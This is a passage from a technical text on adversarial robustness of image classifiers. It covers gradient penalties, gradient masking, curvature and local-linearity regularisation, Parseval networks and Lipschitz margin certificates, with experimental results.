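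where the *dual norm* $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $\delta \cdot g$ over all $\delta$ of size 1. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of absolute values, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. For the linear classifier with $w = (3, 4)$, the dual norms are the 7 and the 5 that divided the score in the distance calculation.

Adversarial training with small perturbations is therefore close to ordinary training with a gradient penalty of weight ε. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the even mixture of clean and one-step adversarial examples used by Goodfellow and colleagues corresponds to a weight of ε/2 on the sum of absolute derivatives. Double backpropagation corresponds to adversarial training with ℓ2 attacks, except that it squares the gradient norm, which has the effect of a larger ε on images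 where the loss is steeper.

The equivalence also reduces the computation needed for the penalty. In *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) move the image a distance of 0.001 in the attack direction and divide the rise in the loss by 0.001, which avoids differentiating a gradient.

In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, average gradient norms closely predicted vulnerability, and penalising them made the networks more robust even to multi-step attacks. But the gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, so the penalty's effect generalised poorly.

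### Where the first-order argument fails

Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by a margin $m$, and the margin changes at a constant rate $s$ towards the boundary. Cross-entropy then becomes the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and its gradient has length $s/(1 + e^{m})$. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged, but it has a drastic effect on the loss:

| | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
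|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 10 |
| Slope of the margin | 1 | 10 |
| True distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.27 | 0.0005 |
| Distance estimated from the gradient | 1.4 | about 1,500 |

The last row estimates the distance to the boundary with a formula from Finlay and colleagues. The formula divides the rise in the loss needed to reach the boundary, where the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69, by the length of the gradient. The estimate is reasonable for the original scores but wrong by a factor of about 1,500 for the rescaled ones, because their loss is nearly flat at the image and rises steeply only near the boundary.

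Rescaling therefore cuts the double-backpropagation penalty by a factor of about 350,000 and also lowers the classification loss. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its scores can bring both the penalty and the loss towards zero without moving the decision boundary. But training need not scale up the scores, and Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised networks gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did.

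A penalty on the Jacobian of the scores closes this loophole, because it rises a hundredfold under the same rescaling. Shrinking the scores still lowers the penalty, again without moving the boundary, but the classification loss limits this because it rises as the margins shrink, reaching 0.64 at a margin of 0.1. The drop from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST does not establish a thirtyfold gain in robustness, because the margins may have shrunk too.

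### How rescaling causes gradient masking

A tiny gradient doesn't necessarily stop an attack. The one-step attack uses only the gradient's signs, which are the same whether the gradient is 0.0005 or 0.27. But if the scores are 1,000 times larger, the gradient contains a factor of about $e^{-1000}$, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. In this simplest form of gradient masking, the attack has no direction to follow, even though the boundary is as close as before.

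Defensive distillation trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, called the temperature. The division is removed when the network is in use, which in effect multiplies the scores by the temperature. With a temperature of 50, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the gradients often vanished and the one-step attack left the images unchanged. Adversarial images made for other networks still fooled the distilled one. Hoffman and colleagues, using a temperature of 100, found that the apparent robustness disappeared when they restored the division for the attack.

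Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the same diagnosis for a published CIFAR-10 defence that did not use distillation. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work far better. Their remedy is to attack a quantity that does not depend on the scale:

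$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the top and bottom equally.

This loss became part of AutoAttack, alongside a cross-entropy attack, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation and one that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a newer form of adversarial training whose masking was hard to detect without rescaling the scores.

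### Penalising curvature

If the loss is flat at an image and steep a short distance away, its gradient must change in between. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces this change. They trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 20 more passes through the data on adversarial images made with DeepFool. With an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under the one-step attack and from 0.2% to 56.9% under twenty steps of PGD. The gap between the attacks shrank because one step finds almost the worst perturbation when the loss is nearly linear.

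They also worked out how curvature affects the distance to an error. Let $g$ be the loss gradient, $\nu$ the greatest curvature in any direction and $c$ the rise in the loss needed for an error. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the shortest perturbation $r^*$ satisfies

$$\|r^*\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

For the original scores in the table, this gives 1.03, close to the true distance of 1. For the rescaled scores it gives 17, better than 1,500 but still badly wrong, because curvature measured at the image itself, like the gradient, misses a steep rise further out.

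Their penalty, CURE, compares gradients a finite step apart:

$$\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x + hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $h$ is the length of the step and $z$ is the direction of the one-step attack. In the two-class example, a step of 1 reaches the boundary. The gradient changes by 0.23 along the way for the original scores and by 5.0 for the rescaled ones, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. With a step of only 0.1 the changes would be 0.02 and 0.0008, and the loophole would reopen.

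On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and twenty steps of PGD, the curvature penalty gave 36.3% robust accuracy on a smaller network and 41.4% on a larger one. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%, with the second figure taken from Mądry and colleagues. To check the larger network for gradient masking, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a hundred steps of PGD, which reduced its accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients, which left it at 44.5%. The penalty needs two backward passes per update, compared with about ten for strong adversarial training.

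### Penalising departures from a straight line

Masking can also come from a jagged loss surface. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with one or two steps of PGD classified about 84% of clean images correctly. Their accuracy under a strong attack was zero, compared with 45.9% for networks trained with four steps. The first-order equivalence suggests a reason. A one-step attack raises the loss by roughly the amount the gradient predicts only if the surface is nearly linear, so training can defeat the attack by making the surface more curved.

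Qin and colleagues penalise the bending directly. They measure the largest error of the straight-line prediction within the allowed set of perturbations:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)\big| .$$

By the triangle inequality, no allowed $\delta$ can change the loss by more than $|\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$. In the two-class example with ε = 1, γ is 0.11 for the original scores and 0.69 for the rescaled ones, so it reflects the steep rise that the gradient at the image does not capture. *Local linearity regularisation* adds two terms to the loss, γ and the change that the gradient predicts for the perturbation where the straight line fits worst. Finding that perturbation takes a search with gradient steps, as in adversarial training, but the search can be short. With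 only two steps and the γ term alone, a CIFAR-10 network kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack.

Qin and colleagues trained the same type of network with each method for their main comparison. One of the methods, TRADES, is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack. Both attacks used in the comparison can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The stronger one targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

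| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under an untargeted attack | Accuracy under an attack on every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Curvature penalty | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| Local linearity | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training leads under the weaker attack but falls behind local linearity under the stronger one. On a deeper network, local linearity reached 52.8% and adversarial training 49.8%. But the network published with TRADES, which has a different architecture, scored 52.6% under the same attack, so the best methods were nearly equal on CIFAR-10.

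The ImageNet results favour the penalty more clearly, at least for small perturbations. With a limit of 4/255, the local linearity penalty kept 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was also higher. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The test used only 1,000 images, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 7 points. At 16/255, both methods had only about 6% accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy was 13 points lower with the penalty.

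### The comparison since 2019

These head-to-head results don't show how today's versions of the methods rank. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan's 2026 survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still covers gradient regularisation, alongside penalties on weights and changes to activation functions. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best model in Bunzel's tally is about 22 points ahead of the 2019 result for local linearity, though under a different attack. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. By 2020, Croce and Hein had already listed extra training data and pre-training among the reasons adversarially trained networks had become more robust, and a fair test would have to give a gradient penalty the same advantages.

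## Parseval networks

A limit on the spectral norms of the weight matrices holds for every input, while the penalties described so far act only near the training images. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet and then suggested penalising these norms. The table shows the running product of those bounds after each layer.

| Layer | Bound for this layer | Product so far |
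|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The geometric mean of the eight bounds is only about 5.5. If every layer had a bound of 1, the product would be 1 at any depth.

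Szegedy and colleagues gave no algorithm for their penalty and did not test it. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) developed and tested such an algorithm in *Parseval Networks*. It keeps the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer close to 1 throughout training.

### From the Lipschitz constant to the loss under attack

Let $L$ be the average loss on clean inputs, and let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the average of the highest loss that an attacker can reach within a distance ε of each input. Then

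$$L_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; L + \lambda\,\Lambda\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network, from pixels to scores, and $\lambda$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores. The proof takes two steps. Moving an image by at most ε changes the scores by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$, and this changes the loss by at most $\lambda\Lambda\varepsilon$. For cross-entropy and the ℓ2 norm, $\lambda$ is at most √2.

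With ε = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 perturbation size on CIFAR-10, and $\Lambda = 1$, an attack can add at most 0.71 to the average loss. This limit is useful because guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. If $\Lambda$ were as large as AlexNet's bound, the limit on the added loss would be about 560,000, which is too large to be useful.

The inequality limits the average loss rather than the number of errors, and it helps only if the clean loss is also small. For example, a network that ignores its input has $\Lambda = 0$ but is useless. Cisse and colleagues give a second reason to keep $\Lambda$ small: a known bound on the gap between training and test loss also grows with $\Lambda$.

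### A rule for each type of layer

In the ℓ2 norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, and ReLU leaves the network's Lipschitz bound unchanged. In the ℓ∞ norm, a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is 9 for the toy matrix with rows $(3, 0)$ and $(4, 5)$.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. Cisse and colleagues treat this as copying the input into overlapping windows, then multiplying each window by a matrix $W$ whose rows are the filters. In one dimension, with filters of width $2k+1$, each input value appears in up to $2k+1$ windows, so copying can multiply the squared length of a change to the input by up to $2k+1$. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $\sqrt{2k+1}$ times the spectral norm of $W$. To cancel this factor, they multiply the output by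 $(2k+1)^{-1/2}$.

For images, the count covers both dimensions. Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, give the general factor, which is √9 = 3 for a 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time. Dividing by 3 is safe but may be excessive. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that a convolution's norm is at least the spectral norm of $W$. If $W$ has a spectral norm of 1 before the division, the 3 × 3 layer can therefore have a true norm anywhere between 1/3 and 1 afterward. Ten consecutive layers at the lower end would shrink every difference by a factor of at least 59,000, and some later part of the network would have to undo that.

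*Residual networks* need a change of design. A residual block computes $x + F(x)$, so that its layers only have to learn a correction to the input. The Lipschitz constants of the two terms add up. If $F$ is 1-Lipschitz, the block's bound is 2, and twelve blocks in a row have a bound of 4,096. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum by a convex combination, that is, a weighted average

$$\alpha_1 x + \alpha_2 F(x), \qquad \alpha_1, \alpha_2 \ge 0, \quad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1,$$

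which is 1-Lipschitz whenever $F$ is. Training learns the two weights along with everything else.

### Orthonormal rows

What remains is to keep the spectral norm of each $W$ at 1. Finding the largest singular value of every matrix after every training step would take too long, so Cisse and colleagues require more than they strictly need: rows of length 1 that are all perpendicular to each other. A matrix with such orthonormal rows is a *Parseval tight frame*, and it satisfies $WW^\top = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. For example,

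$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values of this matrix are 1. It preserves the length of any vector in the plane spanned by its rows and sends the perpendicular direction, $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, to zero.

Setting the length of each row to 1, as in the popular technique of weight normalisation, would be much easier but would not bound the spectral norm tightly. If both rows of a matrix are $(1, 0)$, each has length 1, yet the matrix sends $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, stretching it by a factor of √2. With 2,048 identical rows, the factor is about 45. Perpendicular rows prevent this, because an input that lies along one row has no component along the others.

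Cisse and colleagues write the condition as $W^\top W \approx I$, which cannot hold for a matrix with more columns than rows. In the example, $W^\top W$ is a 3 × 3 matrix of rank 2, while the 3 × 3 identity has rank 3. Qian and Wegman state the condition correctly. The error is harmless in training because the squared Frobenius norms of $W^\top W - I$ and $WW^\top - I$ differ only by a constant, the number of columns minus the number of rows, and so have the same gradient.

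### The update and its effect on a singular value

Each training step first adjusts the weights to lower the classification loss. A second step then pulls every hidden layer's matrix towards orthonormal rows:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, WW^\top W .$$

This is a step of gradient descent on $\frac{\beta}{2}\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2$. (The exact gradient has another factor of 2, which amounts to a different choice of β.) The update leaves the singular directions of $W$ alone and changes only the singular values, each independently of the others:

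$$s \rightarrow (1+\beta)s - \beta s^3 .$$

The update leaves a singular value of 1 unchanged, increases smaller ones and decreases larger ones. This holds for a matrix of any shape. A layer with more outputs than inputs can't have orthonormal rows, but the update still drives its singular values to 1, which makes its columns orthonormal instead.

For the CIFAR datasets, Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003. A singular value of 2 then becomes 2 × 1.0003 − 0.0003 × 8 = 1.9982. When a singular value is near 1, each update removes about 2β, or 0.06%, of its remaining distance from 1. Halving that distance takes about 1,155 updates, or three passes through the CIFAR-10 training set in batches of 128 images. The classification loss also moves the singular values away from 1, so they settle where the two effects balance. Cisse and colleagues reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the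 classification steps, by a factor of 125 during training, and describe no change in β. The matrices should therefore be closest to orthonormal at the end of training.

With β = 1/2, convergence is far faster. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Close to 1, an error of $e$ shrinks to about $1.5e^2$, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. Björck and Bowie published this iteration in 1971 as a way to find the orthonormal matrix closest to a given one. It fails if the initial singular values are too large. A value of 3, for example, would become −9 and then grow in magnitude without limit. Brau and colleagues recommend rescaling the matrix first so that its spectral norm is at most 1. The tiny β in Parseval training makes convergence slow but requires no rescaling, since the iteration remains stable for singular values up to about 80.

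Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, describe the Parseval update as one step of the Björck iteration. With β = 0.0003, the update moves the weights in the same direction as a full Björck step but about 1,700 times less far. Anil and colleagues typically needed around 15 full steps for a close approximation to an orthonormal matrix. They ran two or three steps for each batch during training, and 15 or more at the end. They also made the iteration part of the network, so that training takes its effect into account, whereas Parseval training corrects the weights after each gradient update.

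### Sampling rows and averaging weights

Computing $WW^\top W$ is fast for convolutional layers, whose matrices are small, but slow for large fully connected ones. For the large layers, Cisse and colleagues pick a random 30% of the rows at each step and update only those. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so this reduces it by a factor of about 11. Any given pair of rows is then included in only about 9% of the updates, so making the two perpendicular takes correspondingly longer. They argue that choosing rows uniformly is reasonable because no row of a nearly orthonormal matrix matters much more than another.

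The averaging weights of the residual blocks also need correcting, because a gradient step can change their sum or make one negative. Cisse and colleagues replace them with the nearest nonnegative weights that sum to 1. To find these, they subtract the same amount from each weight and set any negative result to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1. For example, subtracting 0.2 from each of $(0.9, 0.5)$ gives $(0.7, 0.3)$. Subtracting 0.2 from each of $(1.3, 0.1)$ would leave a negative weight, so the amount is 0.3 instead and the result is $(1, 0)$, which switches off the second branch.

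### What the trained layers look like

To check whether such weak corrections suffice, Cisse and colleagues plotted the singular values of the first and fourth layers of a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on CIFAR-10. With Parseval training, the singular values clustered tightly around 1, even though each update used only 30% of the rows. With ordinary training, they spread widely, and nearly as many were small as large. Weight decay pushed many of them close to zero, especially in the higher layers. Cisse and colleagues report similar results for convolutional networks.

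They also counted the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in each hidden layer's values, as a percentage of the layer's size.

| Hidden layer | Weight decay | Weight decay and adversarial training | Parseval | Parseval, images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 89.0% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 82.6% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 81.9% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 56.0% | 19.3% |

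In a layer of 2,048 units, 0.5% is about ten dimensions, equal to the number of classes. With weight decay, the upper layers discard almost everything except what separates the classes. Parseval layers keep over a thousand dimensions, and images of a single class occupy fewer of them than the whole dataset does. Cisse and colleagues conclude that Parseval networks use their capacity better and that the more compact classes make classification easier.

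This follows partly from the constraint, because a square matrix whose singular values are all 1 can't discard any direction, and only the activation function can. Using more dimensions also isn't necessarily a sign of robustness, since the adversarially trained network became more robust while using 0.4% of the available dimensions.

### Accuracy under a one-step attack

The main experiments used wide residual networks, which have fewer but wider layers than standard residual networks. Those for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, had 28 layers, and those for SVHN had 16. Cisse and colleagues attacked them with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues and measured the perturbation $\delta$ in decibels:

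$$20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

Fewer decibels mean a larger perturbation. At 40 dB, the perturbation's Euclidean norm is 1% of the image's. The paper also tests 50 dB (0.3%), 45 dB (0.6%) and 33 dB (2.2%). For an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is half of full brightness, 40 dB corresponds to about 1.3 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, and 33 dB to 2.9. The usual limit of eight steps is about 24 dB for the same image, so all these attacks are small by current standards.

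The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. "Rows only" means orthonormal rows without averaging in the residual blocks, and "Rows and averaging" is the full Parseval method. For the adversarially trained networks, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with one-step adversarial images.

| Dataset and training | Network | Clean | 50 dB | 45 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
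|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| | Rows only | 95.82 | 91.85 | 88.56 | 78.79 | 61.38 |
| | Rows and averaging | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Ordinary | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| | Rows only | 95.59 | 92.31 | 90.00 | 87.02 | 85.23 |
| | Rows and averaging | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
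| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| | Rows only | 81.07 | 70.33 | 63.78 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
| | Rows and averaging | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | Ordinary | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| | Rows only | 80.34 | 69.27 | 62.93 | 53.21 | 52.60 |
| | Rows and averaging | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 95.18 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
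| | Rows only | 97.91 | 97.55 | 96.35 | 93.73 | 89.09 |
| | Rows and averaging | 98.13 | 97.86 | 96.19 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

The largest gain is on CIFAR-100 at 40 dB, where accuracy rises from 44.62% to 55.41%. Without adversarial training, the full method beats the ordinary network at every perturbation size on all three datasets, though by less than one point on SVHN at 40 and 33 dB. It also has higher clean accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, which is unusual for a robustness method.

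In some tests, the ordinary network does better. On CIFAR-10 at 33 dB, orthonormal rows alone give 61.38%, almost six points below the ordinary network. The averaging in the residual blocks evidently matters there, which fits the theory, because the bound can double with every block when residuals are simply summed. On CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, the adversarially trained Parseval network gets 39.56%, compared with 51.78% for the adversarially trained ordinary network and 41.19% for the Parseval network without adversarial training. Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks outperform ordinary ones on clean examples from all datasets, but in their table the ordinary network is ahead on SVHN, with 98.38% to 98.13%.

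Even one-step adversarial training is the stronger defence against larger perturbations. At 33 dB on CIFAR-10, it adds about 18 points to the ordinary network's accuracy, while the Parseval constraints add 2. At 45 and 50 dB, where the perturbations are smaller, the Parseval network does better than the adversarially trained one. Cisse and colleagues infer that the constraints protect against small changes to an image and that adversarial training helps only against larger ones. This is reasonable, but one-step training is also most likely to defeat the one-step attack without making the network robust when the perturbations are large.

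Cisse and colleagues also compared fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and published the results as plots. Parseval training did better than weight decay on both datasets and matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the most robust network combined Parseval training with adversarial training.

Parseval networks also reached high accuracy in fewer passes through the data. Cisse and colleagues suggest this is because the updates keep the weight matrices well conditioned, with no singular value much larger than the others. The updates added negligible time per step for convolutional networks. However, the ordinary networks in this comparison used dropout, which switches off random units during training and often slows convergence, so the constraints may not explain all of the difference in speed.

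### Gaps between the theory and the experiments

The experiments show that Parseval training makes a weak attack, which takes a single gradient step, less effective. Such an attack can miss errors that several steps would find, and networks that Qin and colleagues trained against a one-step attack lost all their accuracy under a stronger one. Nothing in the Parseval method obviously hides gradients, so there's no particular reason to expect a similar collapse without adversarial training, but Cisse and colleagues did not test this with a multi-step attack.

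The one-step attack is also designed for an ℓ∞ limit, while orthonormal rows control the ℓ2 norm. The absolute values in an orthonormal row with 3,072 entries can add up to as much as √3072 ≈ 55, so an ℓ2 bound of 1 allows a much larger stretch in the ℓ∞ norm. At 33 dB, the perturbation of the half-brightness image has an ℓ2 length of about 0.62, which is not tiny, but it isn't the worst perturbation of that length. An ℓ2 attack of the same length would follow the gradient itself rather than its signs, and for small perturbations it would raise the loss at least as much. Cisse and colleagues explain that rescaling the rows would give ℓ∞ robustness, but they did not try it.

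Approximate orthogonality also weakens the bound. If each of 28 layers had a spectral norm of 1.05 instead of 1, the bound would be 1.05²⁸ ≈ 3.9. Cisse and colleagues leave the last layer unconstrained and apply ordinary weight decay to it, so the scores can have any scale. They don't report the Lipschitz constant of a trained network or calculate a certified radius for any image. One could compute both from the trained weights, but the evaluation didn't use the inequality that motivates the method.

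*Batch normalisation*, a common layer that standardises the values in each channel of a network, could undermine the bound entirely. After training, it multiplies each channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}$, where $\gamma$ is a learned scale, $\sigma^2$ is the channel's average variance during training and $c$ is a small constant. With $\gamma = 1$ and a standard deviation of 0.05, it stretches the channel by a factor of about 20. It can also cancel the rescaling of a convolution. Dividing the convolution's output by 3 also divides its standard deviation by 3, so the batch normalisation after it multiplies by a factor three times larger.

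Cisse and colleagues don't cover batch normalisation in their analysis. They list it among the settings of the ordinary networks but don't state whether the Parseval networks used it. Tsuzuku and colleagues write that this work ignored batch normalisation despite its effect on the Lipschitz constant, and they include it in their own bounds. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, make the same criticism and add that β is very small. As evidence that the constraint is loose, they note that Parseval networks can still reduce the training loss to zero, which a tight limit on the Lipschitz constant would prevent.

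### Later tests

Qian and Wegman judged the published robustness of Parseval networks much weaker than that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. They couldn't obtain Parseval networks to attack, so they compared them indirectly. Their own networks keep every layer strictly 1-Lipschitz and add a loss term that rewards large margins, along with activation and pooling functions that preserve more of the distance between inputs. On MNIST, such a network kept 20.3% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3. Removing any one of the three additions reduced this to between 8.9% and 15.1%. A Parseval network has none of them, so it would probably do worse, but this is a guess.

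Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018), in *Laplacian Networks*, reimplemented Parseval training for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and trained each version ten times. They changed the original method by setting β to 0.01, about 33 times larger, fixing both averaging weights at 0.5, and placing batch normalisation before almost every convolution. They kept the one-dimensional form of the convolution factor, which is too small for 3 × 3 filters. The resulting networks therefore have no valid Lipschitz bound of 1 either, so the experiment tests the training method rather than the guarantee.

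Parseval training improved clean accuracy, as in the original experiments. Lassance and colleagues then tested the networks with Gaussian noise, the one-step attack and DeepFool, an iterated attack. In all three tests, the most robust networks combined Parseval training with a new penalty that Lassance and colleagues had proposed, which limits how much the distances between images of different classes can change from one layer to the next. The DeepFool result is useful because it measures distance in ℓ2, the norm that the Parseval constraint addresses. However, they published it as a box plot without numerical values, and DeepFool can overestimate the distance to the nearest error. None of these later papers tested a Parseval network with PGD.

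In the same experiments, Lassance and colleagues also randomly erased 40% of the values inside the networks. This reduced accuracy more for the Parseval networks than for ordinary ones.

In their 2019 paper, Lassance and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10 images altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They compared these networks with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and with Qian and Wegman's network.

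| Network | Error on clean images | Average error on corrupted images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 31.6% | 19.7 points |
| Parseval | 10.2% | 30.5% | 20.3 points |
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 12.8% | 18.8% | 6.0 points |
| Strictly 1-Lipschitz | 20.9% | 28.5% | 7.6 points |

The Parseval network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one on corrupted images, but only because its error on clean images is lower. Corruption raises its error slightly more than it raises the ordinary network's. The last two networks have different architectures, and Lassance and colleagues warn that the comparison is not completely fair. However, error rose by 19.4 points in an ordinary network of the same type as the PGD-trained one, so architecture alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

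They also used random noise to estimate how strongly each network stretches its input around the training images. Parseval networks stretched their inputs less than ordinary networks did, but more than the adversarially trained and strictly 1-Lipschitz networks. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the researchers found no settings that gave a Parseval network good clean accuracy.

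### Parseval regularisation today

Brau and colleagues describe Parseval networks as the origin of the regularisation approach to Lipschitz-bounded networks. Most later work on certified robustness uses layers that satisfy the bound exactly, because a few corrective steps only bring the weights close to orthogonality. Researchers still use the penalty where good conditioning matters more than a guarantee. For example, in continual reinforcement learning, where an agent learns one task after another, they use Parseval regularisation to keep the agent's network from becoming harder to train as the tasks change.

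## What a small Lipschitz constant does and does not guarantee

The argument for Parseval networks, and for every other method that limits the spectral norms of the layers, is that if a network has a small Lipschitz constant, a small change to the input can't change its answer. The full argument needs four premises.

1. Moving the input by a distance $d$ moves the vector of scores by at most $L$ times $d$.
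2. The margin at the image is large compared with $L$.
3. The prediction is correct in the first place.
4. The attacker's perturbations are short enough, in the norm that defines $L$.

Knowing that $L$ is small establishes none of the last three.

### The margin certificate

The first two premises are enough to prove that the label is stable. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores, $y$ the predicted class and $j$ any rival. The gap $F_y - F_j$ is the dot product of $F$ with a vector that has 1 in position $y$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The length of that vector is √2. A perturbation $\delta$ changes $F$ by a vector of length at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, and a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. This holds for every rival. The margin $M(x)$, which is the smallest of the gaps, therefore stays positive as long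 as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\, L}.$$

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the certificate in this form. Once $L$ is known, computing it takes a single pass through the network. The factor √2 covers the case in which the highest score falls while another class's score rises by the same amount. If the network has only one score, whose sign gives the label, the factor is not needed and the radius is $|f(x)|/L$.

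With an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant $L$, each score can change by up to $L\|\delta\|_\infty$, so the margin $M$ can shrink by twice that and the certified radius is $M/(2L)$. Anil and colleagues print a condition for this case that allows a radius four times too large. For the scores $(x, -x)$ at $x = 1$, $L$ is 1 and the margin is 2. The scores tie at $x = 0$, a distance of 1 away, which matches $M/(2L)$, but the printed condition would certify any distance below 4.

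The value of $L$ has to be a true upper bound. Programs usually estimate spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly applies a matrix and its transpose to a vector. As Brau and colleagues point out, the estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. They also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared 98.42% of the MNIST test images robust at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

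A certificate also applies to wrong answers. If a network confidently calls a cat a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will call nearby images dogs too.

### Only the ratio matters

Dividing all the scores by 100 divides both $L$ and every margin by 100, so the labels and the certified radius stay the same. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that, for the same reason, dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant yields a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and the same weaknesses. A 1-Lipschitz network is therefore robust only if its margins are large.

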